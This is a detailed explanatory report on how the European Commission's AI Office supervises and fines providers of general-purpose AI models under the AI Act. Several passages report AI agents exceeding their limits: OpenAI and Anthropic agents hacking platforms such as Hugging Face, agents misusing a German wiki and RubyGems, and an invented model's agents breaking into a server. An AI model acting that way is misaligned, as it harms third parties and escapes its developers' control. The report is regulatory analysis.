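# How the EU investigates and fines providers of general-purpose AI models

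## The law, the regulator and the companies it supervises

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. Its fifth chapter covers general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), the large models on which companies build those products. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces that chapter through its AI Office. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026 allow the Commission to request documents, obtain access to a model to test it, order corrections and, in serious cases, ask a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market. The Commission can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide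 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

According to a European Commission FAQ, a model becomes an AI system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model, and the ChatGPT app is a system that runs on such models. AI agents, which act on their surroundings by calling software tools, typically contain a GPAI model and count as systems, so the rules for GPAI models and the rules for AI systems both apply to them.

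### Which models and companies the rules cover

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many different downstream systems. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

Because "significant generality" is hard to measure, the Commission set a numerical threshold in guidelines of July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on those guidelines, a model normally counts as a GPAI model if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and training a model with one billion parameters (the internal numbers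 that training adjusts) typically takes about 10^23 of them. The working paper on which the Commission consulted had proposed a threshold of 10^22, ten times lower, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final threshold is only indicative, so a model above it can fall outside the rules if it does one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, and a smaller model can be covered if it is competent at a wide range of tasks.

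The duties fall on the provider. Article 3 of the Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as whoever develops a GPAI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. The company's home country does not matter. The Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include downloads, cloud services, access through a programming interface and integration into an app. It also includes purely internal use if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

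It is still unclear whether the rules cover a developer that sells its model only outside the EU if a downstream provider (a company that builds its own AI system on someone else's model) puts the model into a product that reaches European customers. The Future of Life Institute thinks they could, because a recital in the Act extends the rules to models that form part of an AI system, but it adds that this has yet to be confirmed in practice.

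Companies that adapt another firm's model mostly stay outside the rules. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes a provider only if its modification takes more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. For an original trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^24, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires. A company that crosses the threshold need only document its own changes and the new training data.

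The Act places extra duties on providers of a smaller group of models, which it calls GPAI models with systemic risk. A model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for GPAI models in general. The Commission may also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a formal warning from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria for designation, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computation. The model's autonomy and its use of tools can also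 be decisive.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notification, the provider may argue that the model is not among the most capable. The extra duties still apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, including while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, a provider that put off its risk work until the decision would already be in breach.

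The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold alone, by a delegated act (a measure by which it amends limited parts of a law). A review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, found that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The figure is still 10^25 in the European Commission's online edition of *Article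 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. If it stays there as ordinary training runs grow, more companies will come under the strictest duties, and the AI Office will have more of them to supervise.

### What providers must do

Articles 53 to 55 contain the main duties that the Commission can now enforce.

| Duty | Article | Who must comply | Exemption for open-source models |
|---|---|---|---|
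| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | 53 | All GPAI providers | Yes |
| Give documentation to downstream providers | 53 | All GPAI providers | Yes |
| Adopt a policy to comply with EU copyright law | 53 | All GPAI providers | No |
| Publish a summary of the training content | 53 | All GPAI providers | No |
| Appoint a representative in the EU | 54 | Providers based outside the EU | Yes |
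| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | No |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | No |
| Track and report serious incidents | 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | No |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure against attack | 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | No |

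Article 53 requires one set of documentation for the AI Office and another for downstream providers. The first covers the model's architecture, how the provider trained and tested it, the data, the computing resources and the energy consumption, and the provider hands it over on request. The second explains what the model is for, how to integrate it, and what its inputs and outputs are. The provider must make it available without waiting for a request, because a company that builds a medical or recruitment product on the model needs it to meet its own obligations. The copyright policy must include a way to recognise and respect the reservations of rights holders who do not want their works used for training. Of these items, the provider has to publish only the training summary.

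Under Article 54, before a provider based outside the EU puts a model on the market, it must authorise a person or company in the EU, in writing, to act for it. This gives the regulator a contact in the EU even if the provider has no office there.

Article 55 is about large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers report these incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

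A model qualifies for the open-source exemption only if its licence allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it, the provider does not monetise it, and its weights and information about its architecture and use are public. Models with systemic risk never qualify.

Providers must cooperate with the Commission and national authorities under Article 53(3) and send the two-week notification under Article 52. Article 101 allows fines for infringing "the relevant provisions" of the Act but doesn't list them. The Future of Life Institute considers it highly plausible that this phrase covers these procedural duties and the duty to appoint a representative. If so, a company could be fined for failing to notify the Commission of a model even if its safety work was in order.

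### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short, and a company could read "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" in many ways, so the Code of Practice gives more detail. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies, researchers and civil society, and it was published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, then confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance.

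It has three chapters, which Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises measure by measure.

The Transparency chapter includes a standard form for the documentation that Article 53 requires. Signatories keep the documentation up to date, retain it for at least ten years after the model's release, and normally answer a downstream provider's request within 14 days.

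The Copyright chapter deals mainly with how companies collect data from the web. Their crawlers may copy only lawfully accessible content and may not get around paywalls. They must also obey machine-readable refusals, such as a website's robots.txt file, and skip sites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers. Signatories also take technical steps against outputs that infringe copyright and name a contact point for complaints.

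The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and its commitments are much more extensive. Such a provider writes a framework that sets out how it will identify, analyse and reduce risks, including measurable risk tiers with a margin for error. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. It goes ahead with development or release only if it judges the risks acceptable under its own criteria. It submits a report on the model before release, and afterwards it keeps monitoring the model and gives independent evaluators free access. Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on severity; the provider has two days to report one that affects critical infrastructure.

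Twenty-six companies initially signed the code of practice, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 28 signatories in April 2026 and 21 by September. Eight names were gone, none of them a leading model developer, and one was new. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were on both lists.

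Meta refused to sign the Code, saying that it would hold back innovation and that European AI policy was going in the wrong direction, according to Newswav. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list of signatories either. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and is now part of SpaceX according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

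A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) on the Code, when the Commission enforces the Act against signatories, it focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it trusts them more because it can already see their measures. A company that has not signed must report what it does instead and explain why that is enough, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's line by line. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how it works.

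Signing the Code does not give a company immunity. The Future of Life Institute points out that the Code creates no presumption of conformity, which in EU product law is the legal assumption that a company following an approved standard meets the law. Courts still decide whether a company that follows the Copyright chapter has respected copyright law. The Commission said that in the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, but that it would enforce full compliance from 2 August 2026. Signatories can leave at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and companies then decide whether to sign the new version.

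### Who supervises whom

The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no legal personality. Article 3(47) of the Act describes it as a "function" of the Commission, and references to the Office in the Act count as references to the Commission. The Office's staff monitor the market, talk to providers and prepare cases, and the Commission adopts the formal decisions. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Office has 145 staff. Under Article 88, only the Commission can supervise and enforce the rules for GPAI models in Chapter V. A national authority that suspects a provider of breaching them can ask the Commission to act but cannot open its own case.

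For most AI systems, enforcement falls to the member states. Each designates market surveillance authorities, which check products after they go on sale and can fine the companies responsible. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, describes the overall system as a hybrid model and shows that the national part was taking shape slowly. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a single point of contact, but in March 2026 the Commission's list contained only eight of the 27. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, supervises AI systems that EU institutions use.

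The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved part of this work from the national authorities to the AI Office. Under the new Article 75 in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Office alone supervises AI systems built on a GPAI model when the same company, or another company in the same group, developed both. It also supervises AI systems that are, or form part of, the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The rule for same-company systems has exceptions, including regulated products such as medical devices, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems of police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. Over the systems it supervises, the Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority, including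 on-site inspections, and it can make a company's commitments binding. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These powers do not cover the models themselves. If the Office suspects that a chatbot breaks the rules, its officials can enter the provider's premises in the EU, but for the underlying model it has to rely on requests for information, evaluations and orders.

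### From duties to powers: the timetable

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the year between, it received information from providers and held technical compliance dialogues, which are informal talks about how a company meets its obligations. In the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the AI Office calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" and expects to intensify them, with formal powers for cases where talks are not sufficient. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the dates for GPAI models (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

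Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have a longer transition. Their providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Two invented models show the effect. Alder came out in the EU in June 2025 after a training run of 6 × 10^24 operations, and Birch came out there in September 2025 after a run of 4 × 10^25. Both are GPAI models, and Birch is also presumed to be a model with systemic risk because its training run was four times the threshold.

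In December 2026 the Commission can enforce every duty in Articles 53 to 55 against Birch's provider. It can ask for the technical documentation, test the model, order better safeguards, and fine the provider if it never published a training summary or failed to report a serious incident. The provider should also have notified the Commission within two weeks of learning that the training run would pass 10^25 floating-point operations.

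The Commission cannot fine Alder's provider before August 2027 for failing to publish a training summary. It is less clear whether the Commission could request information about Alder today. It has had the power to make such requests since August 2026, but the duties it would be checking do not yet apply to that model.

Alder's provider could still face a case over a chatbot if it also runs one on Alder, even though there is no case for now over the model itself. The chatbot is an AI system, and the rules for AI systems have different start dates. Since 2 August 2026 it has had to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and since 2 December 2026 it has also had to put machine-readable marks on the text it generates. The Act's bans on practices such as harmful manipulation apply to every AI system, however old. Because the same company developed both the model and the chatbot, the AI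 Office would normally be the authority in charge of both.

### Which text prevails

A provider in a dispute with the Commission will meet several kinds of text, and they do not carry equal weight. In descending order of force:

1. **The AI Act**, as the Omnibus amended it. The European Parliament and the member states adopted it, and it binds companies directly. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it with final authority.
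2. **Acts that the Commission adopts under the Act.** These bind companies too, but they may not go beyond what the Act allows. The most important here is Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 of 20 July 2026, the Procedural Regulation, in force since 10 August. It sets the rules for model evaluations and for proceedings that can end in a fine. A delegated act that changed the 10^25 threshold would belong on the same level.
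3. **The Commission's guidelines**, such as those with the 10^23 criterion. They are not binding, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them.
4. **The Code of Practice**, which commits only those who sign it. Breaking a commitment in the Code is not in itself one of the grounds for a fine under Article 101. It becomes dangerous when it points to a breach of Article 53 or 55.

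The two compute thresholds are at different levels of this ranking. The 10^23 criterion is the Commission's reading of the law, so a provider that thinks its model should fall outside it can ask the Court to adopt a different reading. The 10^25 presumption is in the Act itself, so a provider above that threshold has to show that its model lacks the capabilities the Act presumes.

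## How a possible breach comes to the AI Office's attention

Article 89 of the AI Act gives the AI Office a general power to monitor whether providers comply, including whether signatories keep to the Code of Practice. The Office can therefore look into a company on its own initiative, for instance after a press report. But the companies hold much of the evidence, so the Office depends on information from providers, their customers, their staff, national authorities and independent scientists.

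### Notifications and incident reports

The earliest information normally comes from the provider, which has two weeks to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk. That period can start before training ends, so the Commission may learn of a model while the provider is still training it. Under Article 52, the notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the criterion for systemic risk. The Commission must keep a public list of models with systemic risk, and if it discovers one it was not notified of, it can designate the model itself.

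After a model is released, the Office learns of possible breaches mainly through serious incident reports. Under Article 55, a report must reach the Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. The Commission published a standard form for these reports in November 2025, according to Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*. Under the Code, a report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the cause and the provider's response. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. The Act sets no deadline for the Office to respond.

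It is often unclear whether an incident is serious enough to report. Suppose agents running on Birch, the invented model from the previous section, break into a small company's server, read some files and leave. Nobody is hurt and nothing stops working. Birch's provider could argue that this is not "serious harm to property", and it has a commercial reason to do so.

OpenAI's record suggests that companies may read the reporting duty narrowly. In September 2026 Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had notified the AI Office when its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but had filed no formal report when agents used a German wiki as a message board or targeted the software registry RubyGems. OpenAI said that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

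Other accounts of the wiki case differ from Euractiv's, which is later and more specific and is probably right. On 7 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. Several outlets took this to be a report about the wiki, and Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argued that the company had gone beyond its legal duty. But the words EFE quoted do not identify the incident.

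The drafters of the Code tried to make reporting less risky for companies. Signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis points out that signatories must also consider near misses when they reassess their own risks. The Act does not mention near misses, and the Code does not require companies to report each one to the Office. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends making near-miss reports mandatory. It also notes that EU law does not require an independent investigation after an incident, and that the public learned of recent cases only through outside researchers and voluntary disclosures.

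In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack but may not require reports of future incidents. Herbosch is a member of the Scientific Panel.

### Technical compliance dialogues

The AI Office also collects information through technical compliance dialogues, its preferred first tool. These are separate from the structured dialogues that the Act provides for later in a case. The Act sets no rules on who takes part in the technical compliance dialogues, what a company must bring or how long they last. According to the European Commission, the Office uses them to assess compliance, answer providers' questions and improve how providers assess and reduce systemic risks.

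An official told Soares in July 2026 that the Office wanted to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers after its powers took effect. Some researchers and civil-society groups worried that it would be too patient, and urged the Commission in an open letter to use its new tools with resolve. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

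### Complaints from downstream providers

A company that has built an AI system on someone else's model has a formal right to complain under Article 89(2). It may allege a breach of any duty in Articles 53 to 55, if the model is on the EU market. For example, a firm that sells software for summarising medical records might complain that Birch's provider refuses to explain the model's known limitations.

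The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) sets out how these firms can report a suspected breach to the AI Office. The firm fills in a template in any official EU language, signs it and emails it. It must explain why it counts as a downstream provider, describe the facts, identify the provisions concerned and give reasons for suspecting a breach. Supporting documents are optional but encouraged. The firm receives a reference number, and the Office examines the complaint and tells the firm if it is ineligible or outside the Office's remit. The Commission does not commit to a deadline or to opening a case.

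A complainant cannot stay anonymous. The Commission promises confidentiality, but according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the accused provider can read the file when it exercises its rights of defence. The Commission keeps the personal data in the file for ten years after closing the case. The medical software firm would be accusing, under its own name, a supplier its product cannot work without. PPC Land expects this to limit how often companies use the channel, which seems likely, particularly for small firms that could not easily switch to another model.

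### Why citizens and rightsholders have no formal route

The AI Office also runs a general complaint tool, open to any person or organisation. It covers only AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot whose provider also developed the underlying model. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about infringements of Articles 53 to 55. Complainants must give their names, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description of the alleged infringement.

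Article 85 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to "the relevant market surveillance authority", but those authorities have no power over model providers.

A photographer who believes that a provider trained its model on her pictures although she had reserved her rights can sue in a national court. If the provider signed the Code's copyright chapter, she can also write to its contact point for copyright complaints. She can send the AI Office a letter too, since the official who spoke to Soares said that the Office monitors concerns raised by citizens, but the letter would not be a complaint under the Act. If the provider's chatbot failed to tell her that she was talking to a machine, she could use the complaint tool, because that duty applies to the AI system rather than the model.

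A news publisher with the same grievance might be better placed, because if it runs its own chatbot on the model, it is a downstream provider and can complain about the model's copyright policy under Article 89(2). A rightsholder's access to the procedure can therefore depend on whether it builds products on the model it objects to.

### Whistleblowers

Anyone with a professional connection to a GPAI provider, or to the provider of an AI system that the Office supervises, can use the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which the European Commission launched in November 2025. According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, these people include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. Unlike the complaint tool, the whistleblower tool covers the duties of model providers.

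Whistleblowers can remain anonymous throughout. They submit a report and any documents in an EU language, and a secure inbox lets them answer follow-up questions without giving their names. The Office has committed to confirming receipt within seven working days and to saying within fourteen working days whether it has the authority to handle the report. It is to tell the whistleblower about its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

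*EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, describes further safeguards. Three dedicated staff members receive all reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. Whistleblowers don't need proof of a breach, only reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. AIWI assesses the channel favourably, but it advised the Office on the channel's policies and could not check how the safeguards work in practice.

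Many of the people who know most about a possible breach have weaker legal protection against retaliation. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026, but according to AIWI it protects only people whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in California can use the tool but would have to rely on its confidentiality. US securities law might help if the information also showed that the company had misled its shareholders, but that requires a separate procedure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so this gap affects a large share of potential whistleblowers.

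### Requests from national authorities

National market surveillance authorities may find a problem in a model while checking a product built on it. For example, an authority investigating a recruitment tool might trace its faulty rankings to the underlying model, which another company developed. Under Article 88(2), the authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over the model's provider if this is necessary and proportionate to help the authority do its work, but the Commission does not have to agree.

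The authority can also ask the Scientific Panel for expertise. It has to state the purpose of the request and justify it, and the AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving the full request, considering the panel's capacity. Both routes depend on functioning national authorities, and the slow designation of contact points suggests that some member states were not ready. An authority that receives an Article 85 complaint about a product could take the same path, so a citizen's complaint might reach the Commission indirectly.

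### The Scientific Panel and its qualified alerts

Unlike a complainant, the Scientific Panel can issue a formal warning, called a qualified alert, that the AI Office must deal with within a fixed time. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel may issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that a model meets the criteria for systemic risk. The second ground is useful against a provider that has failed to notify its model. An alert must identify a contact point at the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

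*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lays down the procedure for the panel's alerts. At least a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 of the 60, must support an alert. The AI Office may first ask for more information. Once the alert is complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or order measures. If it decides against all of these, it closes the alert. It must inform the AI Board before it acts.

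Panel members can start work on an alert whenever they choose, but the regulation provides for payment only when the AI Office has requested the task. A member leading a task can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider, but only if a third of the panel authorises the request. The member must show that the task would be impossible without the documents, and the Office can refuse.

The Commission opened applications in June 2025 and appointed the members on 1 June 2026, for renewable terms of two years. Members may not have jobs or contracts with AI providers that could affect their independence, and their declarations of interest are public. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these 30 countries should have between one and three seats, but the Commission may leave a seat unfilled if no applicant qualifies or if filling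 it would leave gaps in expertise.

Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, criticised these quotas in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* before the Commission made its choice. He wrote that member states had used their vote on the regulation to press for national seats, and he doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced models. He urged the Commission to use the exception and look for people with direct experience of testing such models, including younger researchers.

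The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists members from all 27 member states, Iceland and Norway, but none from Liechtenstein. Forty-nine members come from these countries, one more than the minimum, and eleven come from elsewhere, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada. Despite the quotas, the panel includes specialists of the kind Zenner wanted, such as Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, who both co-founded organisations that test advanced models. Judging whether stronger candidates lost their places to the national seats would require knowing whom the Commission turned down.

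Alessandro Abate, a member of the panel, is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, according to the European Commission. This complicates the panel's separation from the Office, because he advises the body that would have to rule on an alert.

The Commission had announced no qualified alert by 5 November 2026, when it last updated its page on the panel. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. The panel's secretariat is not expressly required to publish alerts, so an alert could exist without the public knowing. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, an alert would probably have added little because the AI Office had already begun to use its formal powers.

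### Volunteering information or waiting to be asked

Providers must give notice of models with systemic risk and report incidents that are clearly serious, but they can choose whether to report borderline incidents, gaps in their documentation and problems that nobody outside the company has noticed.

The AI Office has so far been quick to question companies that stay out of contact with it. On 29 August 2026, less than a month after its powers took effect, it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues. They had to supply the summaries and explain how they complied with copyright law.

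A company that reports its own incident can still face formal questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their hacking incidents before the public knew, officials confirmed in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). By October the EU was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient and had sent formal requests, according to a summary of the Euronews report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

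A provider that volunteers information can explain an incident in its own words and may be able to settle the matter in talks. But it also gives the Office leads, with no guarantee of leniency. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. Until then, the strongest reason to come forward may be that incidents are hard to keep secret. Independent researchers uncovered both the wiki and the RubyGems episodes, and the Office then asked OpenAI about incidents that others had already described.

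## Requesting information, and answering a request

Once the Commission sends a formal request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act, a provider can no longer choose what to disclose. The Commission can send a request without suspecting a breach. It can also send one before opening the proceedings that can lead to a fine, because the Procedural Regulation (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, 2026) lets it use its investigative powers at that stage. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in November that enforcement always starts with such requests, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

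### What the Commission may ask, and who must answer

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask for the documentation a provider draws up under Articles 53 and 55, such as its record of how it tested a model. The Commission can also ask for any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. A provider may therefore have to write explanations or compile figures that did not exist before the request.

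The information must be necessary for that assessment. The provider of Birch, the invented model with systemic risk, could object to a question about the salaries of its sales staff. It would have a weak case against a question about how many employees can copy the model's weights, because Article 55 requires it to protect the model.

Only the provider has to answer a request under Article 91, which gives the Commission no power to question the cloud company that hosts Birch, the laboratory that tested it or an individual engineer. The AI Office has wider powers over AI systems. Article 75a, which the Digital Omnibus added to the Act, lets officials question staff during an inspection and order a company to preserve data and documents. Article 91 includes no power to order preservation. If Birch's provider routinely deletes its agents' activity logs after 90 days and a request arrives on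 day 100, the logs may be gone.

The Act allows the AI Office to invite the provider to a structured dialogue, a formal conversation, before sending a request. The provider can use it to explain what records it holds before officials decide what to ask.

The request itself must contain:

- the legal basis
- the purpose
- the information that the Commission wants
- the period for answering
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

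These details matter if the Commission and the provider later disagree. The legal basis shows whether the case concerns a model or an AI system, which are subject to different rules. The purpose helps the provider judge whether a question is necessary, and the description of the information requested is the standard for judging whether an answer is complete.

The provider or its EU representative must supply the information. If the provider is a company, the people who can represent it by law or under its statutes, typically its directors, must do so. Lawyers may answer on a client's behalf, but the client remains fully responsible for any errors or omissions and cannot avoid a fine by showing that its law firm made them.

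### Deadlines and delivery

The Act sets no minimum period for answering a request, though the Procedural Regulation gives a provider at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. When the Commission sets a deadline, it must consider the facts, the law and the interests of everyone concerned. A provider that needs longer must ask before the deadline passes and give reasons. The Commission decides whether those reasons are good enough and whether a delay would harm the investigation.

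Under the delivery rules, a provider that waits until the last day to answer could miss the deadline. Suppose Birch's provider receives a request on Friday 4 December 2026 and has ten working days to answer. The period starts on Monday 7 December and ends on Friday 18 December. The provider uploads its answer late that evening, and the Commission acknowledges it on Monday. Under the Procedural Regulation, an answer counts as received on the day the Commission sends the acknowledgement, so this one is late.

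Documents need a qualified electronic signature, the EU's most secure type. If officials cannot open a file or verify its signature, or if the file contains malware, it counts as not received. The Commission must then tell the sender and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem.

### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office had trouble getting information before it had the power to demand it. In March 2026, an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The missing information included the mandatory summaries of training content.

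Press and legal accounts disagree about when the first formal requests went out. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so the date probably comes from the letters themselves. It also fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, which reported Virkkunen as saying that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late, since the news service MLex had also reported the requests by 26 August. The confusion may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests that weekend.

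Accounts also differ on how many companies received requests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that on 26 August a Commission spokesman said more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. The Commission repeated that total on 1 September, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Euractiv, however, wrote that more than 30 companies had received questions about copyright alone. Virkkunen later spoke of about ten companies in the safety group and about 20 in the copyright group, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Those two figures add up to roughly the Commission's total, so Euractiv probably mistook the total for the size of the copyright group. The Commission's total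 is the firmest figure, and every account that separates the groups makes the copyright group the larger.

The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them and that several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). She had told Euractiv that the safety questions did not go to every provider because the Office was already in close dialogue with some of them. OpenAI and Anthropic still received requests, though both had reported their hacking incidents to the Office.

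#### Safety and security

The Commission sent the safety questions to providers of the most advanced models. It asked how they secure their models, and the buildings and equipment that house them, to prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

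Along with the questions, the Commission sent guidance on how outside evaluation should work. According to TVN24, Virkkunen said that evaluating the newest models takes a high level of expertise and enough time. She may have been responding to companies that give testers only a few days with a model before its release, although she did not say so.

In November Virkkunen described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act, according to ECO. Article 55 itself requires providers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, but does not expressly require them to use outsiders. The detailed commitments on independent evaluators are in the Code of Practice. A signatory that tests only in-house would have to explain why it departs from the Code. Meta, which did not sign, could argue that its own tests satisfy Article 55. The guidance does not bind companies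 by itself, but a company that ignores it should expect more questions.

#### Copyright and training data

The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright, according to Euractiv. The Commission also asked for the missing summaries.

Providers must use the European Commission's template for the summary. The template has one section on the provider, the model and the types of training data, one on data sources, and one on processing, including the removal of illegal content. For data collected from the web, the provider must name its crawlers, state when it used them and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The summary must appear on the provider's website by the time the model goes on the market. A provider that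 sent it only to the AI Office would answer the request but would still have to publish it.

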